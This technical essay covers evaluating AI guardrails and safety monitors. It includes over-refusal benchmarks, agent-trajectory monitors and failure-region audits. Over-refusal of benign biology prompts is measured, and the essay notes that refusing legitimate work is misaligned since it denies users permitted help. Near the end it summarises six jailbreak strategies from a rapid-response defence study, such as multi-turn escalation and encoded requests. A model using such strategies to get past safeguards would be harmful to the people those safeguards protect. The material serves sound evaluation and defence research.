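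They wanted to find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmless text from harmful text. In one version they dropped the half of the pairs whose activations differed least, reasoning that the model might not be able to separate the harm from the subject in those cases. A tester should keep those pairs, because a model is most likely to confuse two queries it represents in nearly the same way.

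Minimal edits are the hardest to write, and a language model given only one attempt often fails to change the label. *iFlip* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises each edit using feedback. On average across its experiments, the system's edits flipped the label about twice as often as those from single-attempt methods. The extra revisions also moved the text slightly further from the original. An evaluator who wants a small edit that really changes the label will probably need several drafts.

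### Changing only the target

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimal-edit idea to biology with 47 sets of three prompts, each set covering one protein-design task. In each set, the benign prompt is about a human protein, the borderline prompt is about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use prompt is about a protein under the strictest controls. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm.

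The researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with Kimi K2.6 the highest. Since a third of the prompts are benign, Kimi K2.6 must have refused more than 80% of those. A high refusal rate alone is therefore not evidence of good judgement.

Youden's J is a better summary. Here it is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. However, J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. Those prompts describe legitimate research, so some readers would count the same refusals as mistakes.

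The prompts in a set also differ in more than the protein. In the example Weidener and colleagues publish, the benign and dual-use versions name different software and ask for different binding strengths. These details probably have little effect on whether a model refuses, but a stricter edit would keep them the same.

### Twins that match up to the dangerous step

An AI agent can carry out many harmless steps before a harmful one, so a matched pair has to consist of whole trajectories, the records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) created 512 unsafe trajectories and gave each a benign twin. The two are identical until the step where the unsafe trajectory breaks the agent's access policy. At that step, the twin changes one element, such as a permission or a recipient. For example, the agent might send a personnel file to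 an outside address in the unsafe version and to an authorised colleague in the twin.

This design penalises a monitor that treats everything as suspicious. If the monitor raises an alarm before the harmful version diverges from its benign twin, it also stops the twin, because the two are indistinguishable until then.

Gu and colleagues used the 512 pairs only for training. To test their monitor, they made 327 more loosely matched pairs, each combining an unsafe trajectory from one of two public benchmarks with a safe trajectory of the same task. They counted a pair as correct only if the monitor flagged the unsafe trajectory and passed the safe one. A monitor that flags everything would classify half of the trajectories correctly but would get no pairs right. Random flagging would get at most a quarter of the pairs right.

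| Stage of training | J × 100, all benchmarks | Correct pairs | Flags both | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5 | 36.4% | 55.0% | 7.0% |
| After learning from labelled examples | 46.2 | 70.9% | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| After adding rewards for well-timed intervention | 51.9 | 68.2% | 23.2% | 8.0% |
| After adding feedback on its reasoning | 53.0 | 75.5% | 16.5% | 7.3% |

Scoring pairs reveals a problem in the third row that a developer who looked only at J would have missed. J rose by almost six points, but the share of correct pairs fell slightly. The monitor was catching more violations partly by flagging more trajectories overall, since the number of pairs in which it flagged both rose from about 50 to 76.

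For the medicine family, the evaluator can score each verse about a dangerous combination together with its minimal edit. The model passes if it advises against the dangerous combination and approves the safe one.

### How a pair goes wrong

The benign version may still be harmful. Someone who swaps in a "safe" pair of medicines may choose one that is safe for most adults but not for people with kidney disease, or not at the dose in the verse. A model that adds a warning would then be right, but the evaluator would count the warning as a mistake. As with topical variation, a person who knows the subject has to confirm each pair.

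The two versions may also differ in ways that reveal the label. A generator asked for a harmless verse might make it longer or more polite, or add that a pharmacist has already approved the combination. A guardrail could then use these cues to tell the versions apart without learning anything about medicines.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) shows how strong such clues can be. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 69% of the time, when it should have done little better than always choosing the most common answer. Its accuracy fell to 44% after the researchers retrained it on data that included edited versions with different correct answers, because the edits had removed most of the clues.

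Edits can add misleading clues too if they always change the same thing. If the evaluator makes every benign version by deleting the ban, a guardrail trained on the pairs can learn that bans are harmful and block the verse about the safe medicines. If every benign version swaps the medicines and keeps the ban, the guardrail can learn a list of dangerous names and block the plain question about why they don't mix. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this problem mathematically under the name "incomplete edits" and suggests that it is common when editors rely on simple patterns. A family should therefore include some benign versions of each type.

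Finally, a benign query can be too unlike the unsafe example to test the guardrail. Almost any guardrail would allow a question about the capital of France, so adding 100 such questions would lower the over-refusal rate without improving the guardrail. This is another reason to report the three kinds of match separately. An over-refusal rate of 2% across 180 easy queries and 20 minimal edits could mean that the guardrail blocks four of the minimal edits.

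### Checking the labels

A reviewer who knows a query came from the benign half will tend to see it as benign, so the evaluator should shuffle the two halves together, remove the labels and the target model's replies, and have at least two people label each query independently. For the hazard questions, the reviewers should decide whether the model can safely do exactly what the user asks or must add a warning.

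Gu and colleagues used a partly blind check for the steps in their trajectories. One model proposed a label, and a second model accepted, revised or rejected it without seeing the first one's reasoning or the original dataset's label. The researchers also told the second model to look for specific mistakes, such as treating a refusal as a violation or inventing a purely hypothetical harm. But the second model saw the proposed label, which could have influenced its decision. For the 512 pairs, GPT-5.6 wrote the tasks, generated the trajectories and reviewed the results, so it may have missed its own errors.

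To check whether the wording reveals the label, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict the label from surface features such as length, punctuation and politeness. The evaluator should leave the names of the medicines out of the classifier's input, because those legitimately determine the right answer. Each pair must go entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data. If the surface features don't predict the label, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time on 100 test pairs, give or take seven points. If it scores 65%, the evaluator should find out which feature predicts the label and rewrite the queries so that it no longer does.

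Weidener and colleagues ran two simpler checks. They found no technical words that appeared at only one level of risk, and no significant difference in prompt length between the levels. The length result is weak evidence because, with 47 prompts per level, the test detects a difference only if the share of prompts below some length differs by at least about 28 percentage points, so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

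### When reviewers disagree

Some queries have no agreed label. For example, either a worried parent or someone who intends harm could ask how far a person can exceed a recommended dose before it becomes dangerous. Adding reviewers may not settle the label, because they may disagree about policy rather than the facts.

Researchers handle such cases differently. Yu and colleagues applied a strict standard to replies, counting any that their judge called "controversial" as harmful. Weidener and colleagues kept a borderline level, and they also wrote 15 control prompts so specific and plainly harmful that any knowledgeable reviewer should expect a refusal. Three of the 19 models refused those prompts in only one attempt out of 75. For these three, a low refusal rate on benign prompts is weak evidence of good judgement, since they hardly refuse anything.

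How an evaluator counts disputed cases can decide the result. Jordan sent refused benign prompts to each model four more times to see how many it would sometimes answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how Jordan counted replies on which the two judges disagreed. An evaluator should give disputed queries their own label and report the over-refusal rate with and without them.

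### Correcting an over-refusal rate

Suppose the target model refuses 30 of the 200 queries in the benign half, an apparent over-refusal rate of 15%. Reviewers look at those 30 and find that ten were harmful after all. The model was right to refuse them, and they never belonged in the benign half, so they come out of both the count of refusals and the total:

20 / 190 = 10.5%

Subtracting them only from the refusals would give 20 out of 200, or 10%, which is slightly too low. Leaving them in would count the evaluator's mistakes as the model's.

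The corrected rate is still biased, because the reviewers looked only at the refusals. Some of the 170 queries that the model answered may be harmful too. If 17 of them are, the benign half has 173 queries and the over-refusal rate is 20 out of 173, or 11.6%. More importantly, the model would then have answered 17 harmful queries that the evaluator counted as successes. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the answered queries, mixed with the refused ones so that they can't tell which ones the model refused.

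The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. Across all of Jordan's prompts, a program that searches for typical opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models working together gave 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the program gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because that model tends to refuse conversationally.

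### How accurate the judges are

Even when the queries are labeled correctly, the failure rate depends on how a judge labels the replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The first set has 400 replies from four older models, including refusals. The second has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so it concentrates on harder cases. Humans counted 73 of those 330 replies as successful attacks.

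Five of the judges are methods that run on a language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that only the methods differed. The sixth, HarmBench, is a separately trained classifier. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, did best on both sets, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies and 95.2% of the 330. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the 330.

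Only 64.7% of the replies that JailbreakBench flagged were real successes, so an evaluator who used the flagged replies as examples of the failure would be wrong about more than a third of them. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged 85 replies, of which 30 were false alarms, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. The total of 85 is fairly close to 73 only because the false alarms and misses partly cancelled out.

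The comparison is limited because both sets are in English and each came from a team that also proposed one of the six judges. The JADES team created the set of 400, although JADES also did best on the other set. The shared model may not be the one that each judge's designers recommend, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about the judges as released.

An evaluator can calculate how such errors distort a family's failure rate. If r is the true rate, s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, then:

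measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

On the 330 replies, JailbreakBench had an s of about 75% and an f of about 12%, while JADES had about 92% and 4%. If those error rates held elsewhere, the two judges would give these results:

| True failure rate | Measured with JailbreakBench | Measured with JADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 47.8% |

A weak judge makes the failure rates of different queries look more alike. The medicine questions failed ten times as often as the food questions, at 50% and 5%, but with JailbreakBench's error rates the measured ratio would be only about three to one. A developer who repaired the model perfectly would still see a measured failure rate of almost 12%, and might keep training it to fix failures that don't exist.

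Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The estimate is only as accurate as s and f, and both depend on the replies being judged. Obvious refusals are easy to judge, so f would probably be lower in a set that included them. The evaluator should therefore measure the judge's errors on the family's own replies. If people label 100 replies as safe and the judge flags 12 of them, f is 12%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to correct a rate near 50%, but not one near 5%. The labelled sample also needs replies from every topic, because a judge that is accurate on medicines may make many errors on wiring.

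## Measuring whether the family is too narrow or too broad

Suppose the evaluator has checked the labels, allowed for the judge's errors, and found that the model gives harmful replies to half of the harmful queries in the family. This result suggests that the description fits the problem well, but it can't show whether the description is too narrow. The generator wrote every query on the hypothesis that a ban on warnings causes the failures, so none of them could reveal a failure in a request without a ban. Another thousand queries from the same generator would measure the failure rate more precisely, but they still wouldn't test anything the description leaves out.

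Coverage, the share of the failure region that the description includes, depends on three quantities under the stated distribution D. Let c be the share of queries that fit the description, π its purity (the share of those queries that fail), and ρ the failure rate among queries that don't fit. Then:

coverage = cπ / (cπ + (1 − c)ρ)

Running the queries in the family estimates only π, the failure rate inside the family. Coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside the family, also depends on ρ, the failure rate outside it. If 1% of queries fit the family's description and 80% of those fail, coverage is 89% when ρ is 0.1% but 29% when ρ is 2%.

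### Purity needs a fair sample

Purity is the easier number to estimate. The evaluator takes a fair sample of the queries that fit the description, runs them and counts the failures. The sample is no longer fair if the generator discards queries that didn't cause a failure. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right about 90% of pictures of "zebras with people". A program that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and anyone who sees those results could conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

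Keeping every attempt solves that problem, but the generator's queries may still differ from the ones people send. Every hazard question in the harmful half of the family concerns a real danger, because the evaluator asked for that. Users who forbid warnings also ask about safe things, and the model usually answers those questions correctly. A description can therefore produce failures half the time in the family but much less often in real use.

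### Failures found without the hypothesis

To estimate coverage, the evaluator needs failures that somebody found without using the description. Real traffic is the best source when available, because a random sample of logged requests represents D, including requests nobody thought to test. This matters because AI developers usually care about the situations that will arise after release, whereas software testers typically try to cover a program's possible inputs evenly (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*).

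When failures are rare, measuring them in traffic takes many prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a tester must run without a harmful reply to double the odds that a model's harm rate is half of some feared level. The number is 138 if the feared level is 1%, and the same formula gives about 1,400 if it is 0.1%. Past traffic also omits future attackers.

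Other teams' attacks fill part of that gap because they include deliberate and unusual queries. But teams tend to publish the attacks that worked, and many copy the same popular jailbreaks. An evaluator can calculate what share of the failures found by another team fits the description, but that share depends on which attacks the team tried and published, and it may differ greatly from the share in ordinary use.

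Checking the description against a second seed takes even less work, and a seed that doesn't fit proves the description is incomplete. A match is much weaker evidence that it is complete, because a description that covers only 30% of failures would still include a randomly chosen one 30% of the time. If five independent seeds all fit, the evaluator could rule out coverage below about 55% with 95% confidence, provided the seeds were a fair sample of failures.

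A different generator can supply as many queries as the budget allows, but they may cover much the same cases as the first generator's. *PROBE* (2026) reports this kind of overlap among AI agents looking for bugs in code. Across 28 types of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with one another a median of 6.3 times as much as with a human reference set. Other models also tended to find the same reference bugs as Luna. Another model found a reference bug 87% of the time when all nine Luna runs had found it, and 5% of the time when none had.

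Finding bugs is a different task from writing adversarial queries, but there is little reason to expect query generators to be more independent of one another than bug-finders are. Adding a new model may therefore produce many more queries without adding many new ideas.

### An audit of logged requests

The evaluator's current description is "requests for advice about a physical hazard that forbid warnings". To test it, the evaluator draws 2,000 advice requests at random from the logs. One group of reviewers decides which requests fit the description, without seeing the replies. A second group decides which replies are harmful, without knowing which requests fit. These counts are invented:

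| | Harmful reply | Safe reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the description | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Does not fit | 20 | 1,860 | 1,880 |
| Total | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

Coverage is 30 out of 50, or 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 46% to 74%. Purity is 30 out of 120, or 25%, with an interval from roughly 17% to 33%. The description is too narrow, because it misses two in five failures, and too broad, because three out of four requests that fit it got safe replies. A guardrail that blocked every such request would stop 30 harmful replies but also 90 safe ones.

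The coverage estimate is based on only 50 failures among 2,000 requests, which gives it a margin of error of 14 points. Cutting that to seven would take about 190 failures, or some 7,500 requests. Even if none of the 1,880 requests outside the description had failed, their true failure rate could still be about 0.16%, and coverage could be as low as 91%.

The judge's false alarms matter more here than within the family because nearly all the replies are safe. At the error rates in Mu's comparison, even JADES would flag 76 safe replies along with about 46 of the 50 real failures. Most of the false alarms would come from requests that don't fit the description, because there are so many such requests. Measured coverage would fall to about 25%, and the evaluator would look for causes of failures that never happened. People should therefore check every flagged reply, along with a sample of the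 others for missed failures.

The audit has only one reply per request, so strictly speaking it measures the share of harmful replies that the description covers. This gives more weight to requests that often get harmful replies.

### Revising the description

The evaluator now reads the 20 missed failures. Eleven are questions about physical hazards that ask for a one-word answer, which leaves no room for warnings even though the questions don't forbid them. Another five forbid warnings but concern loans or taxes, where the harm would be financial. The last four have nothing obvious in common with the rest or with one another.

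The 90 safe replies help to tighten the description. In 60 of them, the right answer needed no warning, so the ban did no harm. Many of the food questions in the earlier test may also have needed no warning. In the other 30, a sound answer needed a warning, and the model gave one despite the ban.

Both sets of cases suggest a new description, "requests that should be answered with a warning but whose instructions leave no room for one". It drops the 60 requests that needed no warning and adds the one-word and financial questions, which account for 16 of the missed failures. Coverage on the same 2,000 requests rises to 46 out of 50, or 92%. If the new description also takes in 24 requests that got safe replies, purity rises to 46 out of 100.

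The four unexplained failures are better left out, because a description loose enough to include them would also cover many harmless requests. Each of the four can instead serve as a new seed.

The improved figures are too optimistic, because the evaluator wrote the new description after reading the failures it now includes. With enough clauses, a description could reach 100% on any sample. The evaluator therefore needs to audit a new sample. Suppose that in another 2,000 requests, 48 fail, 95 fit the new description and 34 do both. Coverage is then 71% (34 of 48) and purity 36% (34 of 95), both well below the figures from the first sample.

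Those results still look better than the original 60% and 25%, but the two audits used different requests, and the 11-point rise in coverage has a margin of error of about 19 points. It would be fairer to apply both descriptions to the fresh sample, so that both are measured against the same failures. The evaluator also has to test the new causal claim by removing "answer in one word" from some of the failing questions, since an audit shows only that the instruction and the failures occur together.

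### Estimating how many patterns remain unfound

An evaluator without access to logs can make a rough check by comparing two searches. Suppose one team finds 40 distinct failure patterns, a second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the patterns, the first team's 40 are also about 40% of the total, so there are about 100 patterns.

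This method is called capture–recapture. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which applies it to two incomplete records of deaths, gives the usual formula:

N = N_A × N_B / N_AB = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the two teams have found 58 different patterns, so about 42 would remain to be found. Even if every assumption holds, the lists are so short that the 95% interval for the total is wide, from roughly 65 to 130.

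The French study lists four conditions, which carry over to failure patterns as follows:

- Independence: the first team's finding a pattern must not change the second team's chance of finding it.
- Matching: the evaluator must recognise when both teams have found the same pattern. If a stricter reader counted only nine matches, the estimate would rise to 133, and with 15 it would fall to 80.
- Equal chances: every pattern must be equally easy for a given search to find.
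- A closed population: the set of patterns must not change, so both teams have to test the same version of the model with the same settings.

Independence is the hardest to achieve. When a case on one list is more likely to appear on the other, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. If the second team sees the first team's list and deliberately looks elsewhere, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

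Two teams can produce dependent lists without communicating. According to *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data*, unequal chances of detection are enough to create positive dependence. Suppose there are 150 patterns, of which 50 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each team finds 60% of the easy patterns and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 40 patterns, and 19 appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 84 patterns, little more than half the true number.

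Shared blind spots are worse because the lists can't reveal them. If both teams write only in English, neither list can include patterns that appear only in other languages, whether there are five or 500. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* repeats a warning that researchers can't directly test either independence or equal chances. The review of French databases strongly recommends at least three sources, which allow some check on dependence between two of them. Three sources still wouldn't reveal a blind spot common to all of them.

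AI systems appear to share blind spots. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code with known vulnerabilities. The three leading agents together found about nine in ten. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the top four and missed 23, "far more than independent errors would predict". Two generators built on similar models will probably make the estimate too low, so the figure of 100 is better read as "probably at least 100".

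### How often a new pattern will appear

Capture–recapture counts a pattern that occurs once a year the same as one that occurs every hour. A developer may care more about the chance that the next request will produce a new kind of failure. A simple estimate of that chance is the number of patterns seen exactly once divided by the number of requests. If six patterns each appeared once in the 2,000 audited requests, the chance is about 0.3%. Since the overall failure rate is 2.5%, roughly one failure in eight would be of a new kind.

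The reasoning is that patterns seen only once resemble those the audit only just missed. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs, *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) reports an average estimate of 29.3% after 25 encounters, compared with a true value of 27.7%. The estimate is cautious on average, but an estimate from a single sample can still be too low.

A developer who recalculates this number after every test and stops when it looks low will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound that remains valid no matter how often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, their bound was tighter than a standard one corrected for repeated checking. They also extend the method to an imperfect judge and to test tasks drawn from a different distribution.

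Their guarantee depends on what counts as new. A failure might be new if it belongs to an unseen category in a fixed list, if it is far enough from earlier failures in an embedding, or if none of the existing repairs would have prevented it. The last definition suits a developer best, since two failures that need the same repair are in practice the same problem. With that definition, the estimate also depends on how well the developer can predict what a repair will do.

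### ProbeLLM's broad and local searches

Both kinds of estimate depend on somebody first grouping failures into patterns. ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, automates both the search for failures and the grouping. It alternates between two kinds of search. The broad search sorts the questions tried so far by topic, shows a generator one example from each group, and prompts it to write a question on something different. This can find failures beyond the current description. The local search makes small changes to an existing question, such as swapping a name, while staying on the same topic, which can show how far a known failure extends.

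ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to divide its budget. Each question is a node in a tree, and new questions branch off from it. To choose among the questions v below a question u, the program compares scores:

score(v) = p̂(v) + β√(log N(u) / N(v))

Here p̂(v) is the share of new questions generated from v's branch that the target model got wrong, and N is the number of times the program has expanded a branch. The first term is larger for branches that have already produced failures, and the second is larger for branches the program has hardly tried. A larger β puts more weight on exploration. The program uses the same kind of rule to choose between broad and local search.

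ProbeLLM has a language model describe each error by comparing the target's answer with the correct one. It embeds that description together with the question, because grouping the failures by their text alone would mostly sort them by subject. A clustering program then finds dense groups and sets aside failures that belong to none.

A language model writes a description of each group from a few typical failures at the group's centre, some failures at its edge, and, for each edge failure, the most similar question that the target answered correctly. Huang and colleagues reason that the description would be vague without the typical failures, too broad without the edge failures, and unable to distinguish failure from success without the correct answers. In the hazard family, an edge pair might be a question about reheating rice that the target fails and a similar question about storing bread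 that it answers correctly. Comparing the two could suggest that the need for a warning matters more than the topic.

### What ProbeLLM found

ProbeLLM generated test questions for 12 models, starting from questions in five public benchmarks, with up to 100 search steps per benchmark. The models got 31% to 90% of the generated questions wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier system called AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, a jailbreak method with a different purpose.

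These rates don't estimate purity, because they cover every question in ProbeLLM's search for failures. A better sign of breadth is that ProbeLLM found 10 to 19 groups of failures in each of four models, compared with two to six from the existing benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues also clustered equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks together. They conclude that ProbeLLM covers most of the benchmarks' failure modes and adds many new ones. This is close to a test of coverage, but the two sources aren't independent, because ProbeLLM's starting questions came from the same benchmarks.

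Five human annotators accepted about 94% of the reference answers as correct and agreed with the automatic judge in every case they reviewed. When shown four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence. But a description that summarises its examples well can get a high rating and still predict new failures badly.

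Across five models, the grouping also left out between 32% and 51% of the failures, so no description accounts for them. Some may be isolated mistakes, and others may be the first examples of patterns that the search didn't explore further.

ProbeLLM so far handles only questions with checkable answers, which makes its judge much more reliable. The medicine question qualifies because the combination is either dangerous or safe. It is harder to judge whether a reply gives meaningful help to a criminal, and Huang and colleagues leave such open-ended cases to future work.

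### A statistical model of where failures lie

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) predicts failures across a whole space of possible inputs. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the chance of failure at an untested point from the results at nearby points. Each estimate comes with a measure of uncertainty, which grows with distance from the tested points, so an evaluator can tell a region that is probably safe from one that nobody has examined.

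A person first defines the space as a set of categories, each with a list of keywords. A language model chooses one keyword from each category, another program turns the combination into a test input, and the target either passes or fails. AutoODD converts the keywords into embeddings and updates a separate Gaussian process for each category. On a fixed fraction of steps, such as 10%, the statistical model overrides the language model's choice. (The paper describes the override in one place as picking the input most likely to fail, and in another as picking the most uncertain one.)

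The researchers first tried this on a classifier of coloured handwritten digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour. They created known failures by leaving images out of the training data: every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random combinations. AutoODD found the failures much faster when they shared a digit or a colour than when they were random, as one would expect of a method that learns from neighbours. This suggests that failures needing two features together, such as verse and a ban, would be hard for separate one-category models to represent.

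A second test used a system that detects other aircraft from video, with 1,440 possible combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. The statistical override found failures faster than random choice. It also found many more than the language model did without an override, even when the model had access to the statistical estimates. Martin and colleagues warn that a search that only exploits known patterns can miss failures elsewhere.

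The categories set a firmer limit. If nobody includes "asks for a one-word answer" among the keywords, AutoODD can test every combination and still miss the 11 failures the audit found. The researchers hope to remove the need for a human to define the space.

### Earlier work on vulnerable regions

Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, looked for "vulnerable semantic regions", areas of meaning where a model tends to give harmful replies. They sent models adversarial questions, scored each reply for harmlessness from 0 to 1, and compared ways of clustering the questions.

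Clustering only the successful attacks can mark an area as vulnerable even when most attacks there failed, because the failures are discarded first. In the audit, this would mean studying the 50 harmful replies and discarding the 1,950 safe ones. Clustering all the questions first and then picking the worst clusters can miss a small vulnerable area if it is grouped with a large safe one.

The researchers' preferred method starts with every question in its own cluster and merges those closest in meaning, but only if the replies have similar scores. On the model mpt-instruct, its five worst clusters had an average harmlessness of 0.13, compared with 0.31 when the researchers discarded the failed attacks before clustering and 0.45 when they clustered first and filtered later. The method did best on most of the five models.

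The regions often spanned more than one predefined category of harm, which is a reason to audit outside the seed's topic. Kour and colleagues caution that a different embedding could have given different regions.

### How well discovery methods recover known failures

An evaluator normally can't check whether a proposed region is correct, because the true region is unknown. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by training image classifiers to have failures they chose. They trained the classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square, but mislabelled the training pictures in one to three chosen groups, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. They then ran four discovery methods on 100 of these setups.

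A proposed group counted as part of a true failure if at least 80% of the group's pictures belonged to that failure. A true failure counted as discovered if such groups together included at least 80% of the failure's pictures. Several narrow groups could therefore count as one discovery, as when "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" together cover "zebras".

| Method | Failures discovered, synthetic images | Failures discovered, real photographs |
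|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The results were worse on photographs even though the researchers relaxed both thresholds to 50%. All four methods also did worse when a classifier had more planted failures. Much of the trouble came from merging two or more true failures into one group. An evaluator who merged language-model failures in the same way might write one description for two causes and fix only one of them.

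On the synthetic images, only 2% to 9% of the proposed groups were false discoveries. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate that rate for the photographs, because a group that matched none of the planted failures might still be a real failure. The same problem arises with language models. An evaluator could plant a known failure in a test model, much as Google DeepMind did with hidden instructions, and check how much of it the whole procedure recovers. Success would be encouraging, but natural failures may be less clearly defined than planted ones.

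### Whether there is a single region

The evaluator's choice of threshold, judge and target model defines the failure region F, but there are good reasons to doubt that F forms one connected area that a sentence could describe.

Several causes can produce the same symptom. The model might approve one dangerous combination because of a ban on warnings and another because it has learned something false about the medicines. Both would fit the description "approves dangerous combinations" and might be among the audit's 30 matching cases, but retraining the model to handle bans would correct only the first.

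Queries may be close in an embedding because they share a topic or wording, so closeness doesn't show that they fail for the same reason. Huang and colleagues' proof that local search will confirm a failure mode assumes that every query in a region around a failure has at least some minimum chance p of failing. The probability that n independent attempts in that region produce another failure is then at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 89% for ten attempts if p is 0.2. The proof shows that more failures will turn up if such a region exists, but not that one exists or that the second failure has the same cause as the first.

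The shape of the region also depends on the threshold. Munshi and colleagues found no unsafe cells on GPT-5-Mini because they counted only severity scores above 0.5, and the highest score was 0.50. Since the filled cells averaged 0.47 and none scored above 0.50, at least about 70% of them must have scored above 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore have classified most of the filled cells as unsafe.

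The map also depends on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues' method filled 36% of the grid and found 146 unsafe cells, while PAIR filled 63% and found 73. Results can also vary between runs of the same method. Three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3 found an average of 146 unsafe cells, with a standard deviation of 77. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that reducing queries to two dimensions loses information, so neighbouring cells may be less alike than they look.

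The regions where models fail also differ from model to model. In Kour and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between two models' scores on the same attacks never exceeded 0.26. These regions can also change between versions of the same model. In the code-review test, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed four that the older model had found. A description that passed an audit on one version therefore needs to be audited again on the next.

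Despite these doubts, a description can predict failures even if it doesn't mark a true boundary. In the first audit, 25% of the requests that fitted the description failed, compared with about 1% of the others. So knowing whether a request fits is useful even if the 30 failures have two causes and the other 20 have several more. A developer can use that difference to decide which requests a guardrail should check more closely, or where to look for more failures.

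Prediction is a weaker basis for retraining the model, because a change that removes one cause may leave the others in place. Prediction can also fail when users' requests change. If the 25% came mostly from questions about medicines and next month's requests are mostly about wiring, purity could change a great deal even with the same model and description. An evaluator who knows the cause has a better chance of anticipating that change than one who knows only the correlation and must wait for the next audit.

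## What happened when generated families were used to repair guardrails

The evaluator's revised description, "requests that should be answered with a warning but whose instructions leave no room for one", covered 71% of the failures in a fresh sample. Another way to test the description is to train a guardrail on the family of queries generated from it. If the family matches the failure region, the guardrail should block variants that weren't in its training data and still allow harmless requests.

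A guardrail suits this test because it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. A developer can retrain it in hours and restore the old version if the repair goes wrong.

### Rapid Response and its six strategies

Peng and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in 2024. They took six known jailbreak strategies:

- having one model revise a request until another answers it
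- hiding the request inside a routine task, such as completing some code
- asking the model to attach a warning instead of refusing
- filling a long prompt with examples of compliance
- escalating gradually over several turns
- writing the request in a code

The defender saw as little as one successful example of each strategy. A generator, Llama-3.1-70B, read the example, summarised the strategy behind it, and then wrote a new prompt applying that strategy to a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Five defences then used the results in different ways:

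- Fine-tuning: retrain the guardrail on the generated prompts and an equal number of benign ones.
- Pattern matching: have a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and block any prompt that fits one.
- Embedding filter: train a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts.
- Worked examples: show the guardrail the five known attacks most similar to each incoming prompt.
- Defensive suffix: add a sentence to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles.

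The researchers tested the defences on three models, each behind the guardrail Llama-Guard-2. One set of test attacks applied the same six strategies to new requests. The other used altered versions of the strategies, such as ones with a different code or routine task.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the altered ones.

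The guardrail may have effectively seen some of the new requests already, which could account for part of the 99.6%. Each set of attacks used 100 requests from AdvBench, and no request appeared in two sets, but Golchin and Wetter found that many AdvBench entries are near-copies of one another.

### Why altered attacks got through more often

The generator was instructed to keep the example's strategy and structure but change the harmful request. This topical variation produced training data that covered many requests in much the same form, whereas the altered attacks changed the form. A guardrail trained on 1,000 requests in one code learns a good deal about that code, but perhaps little about codes in general.

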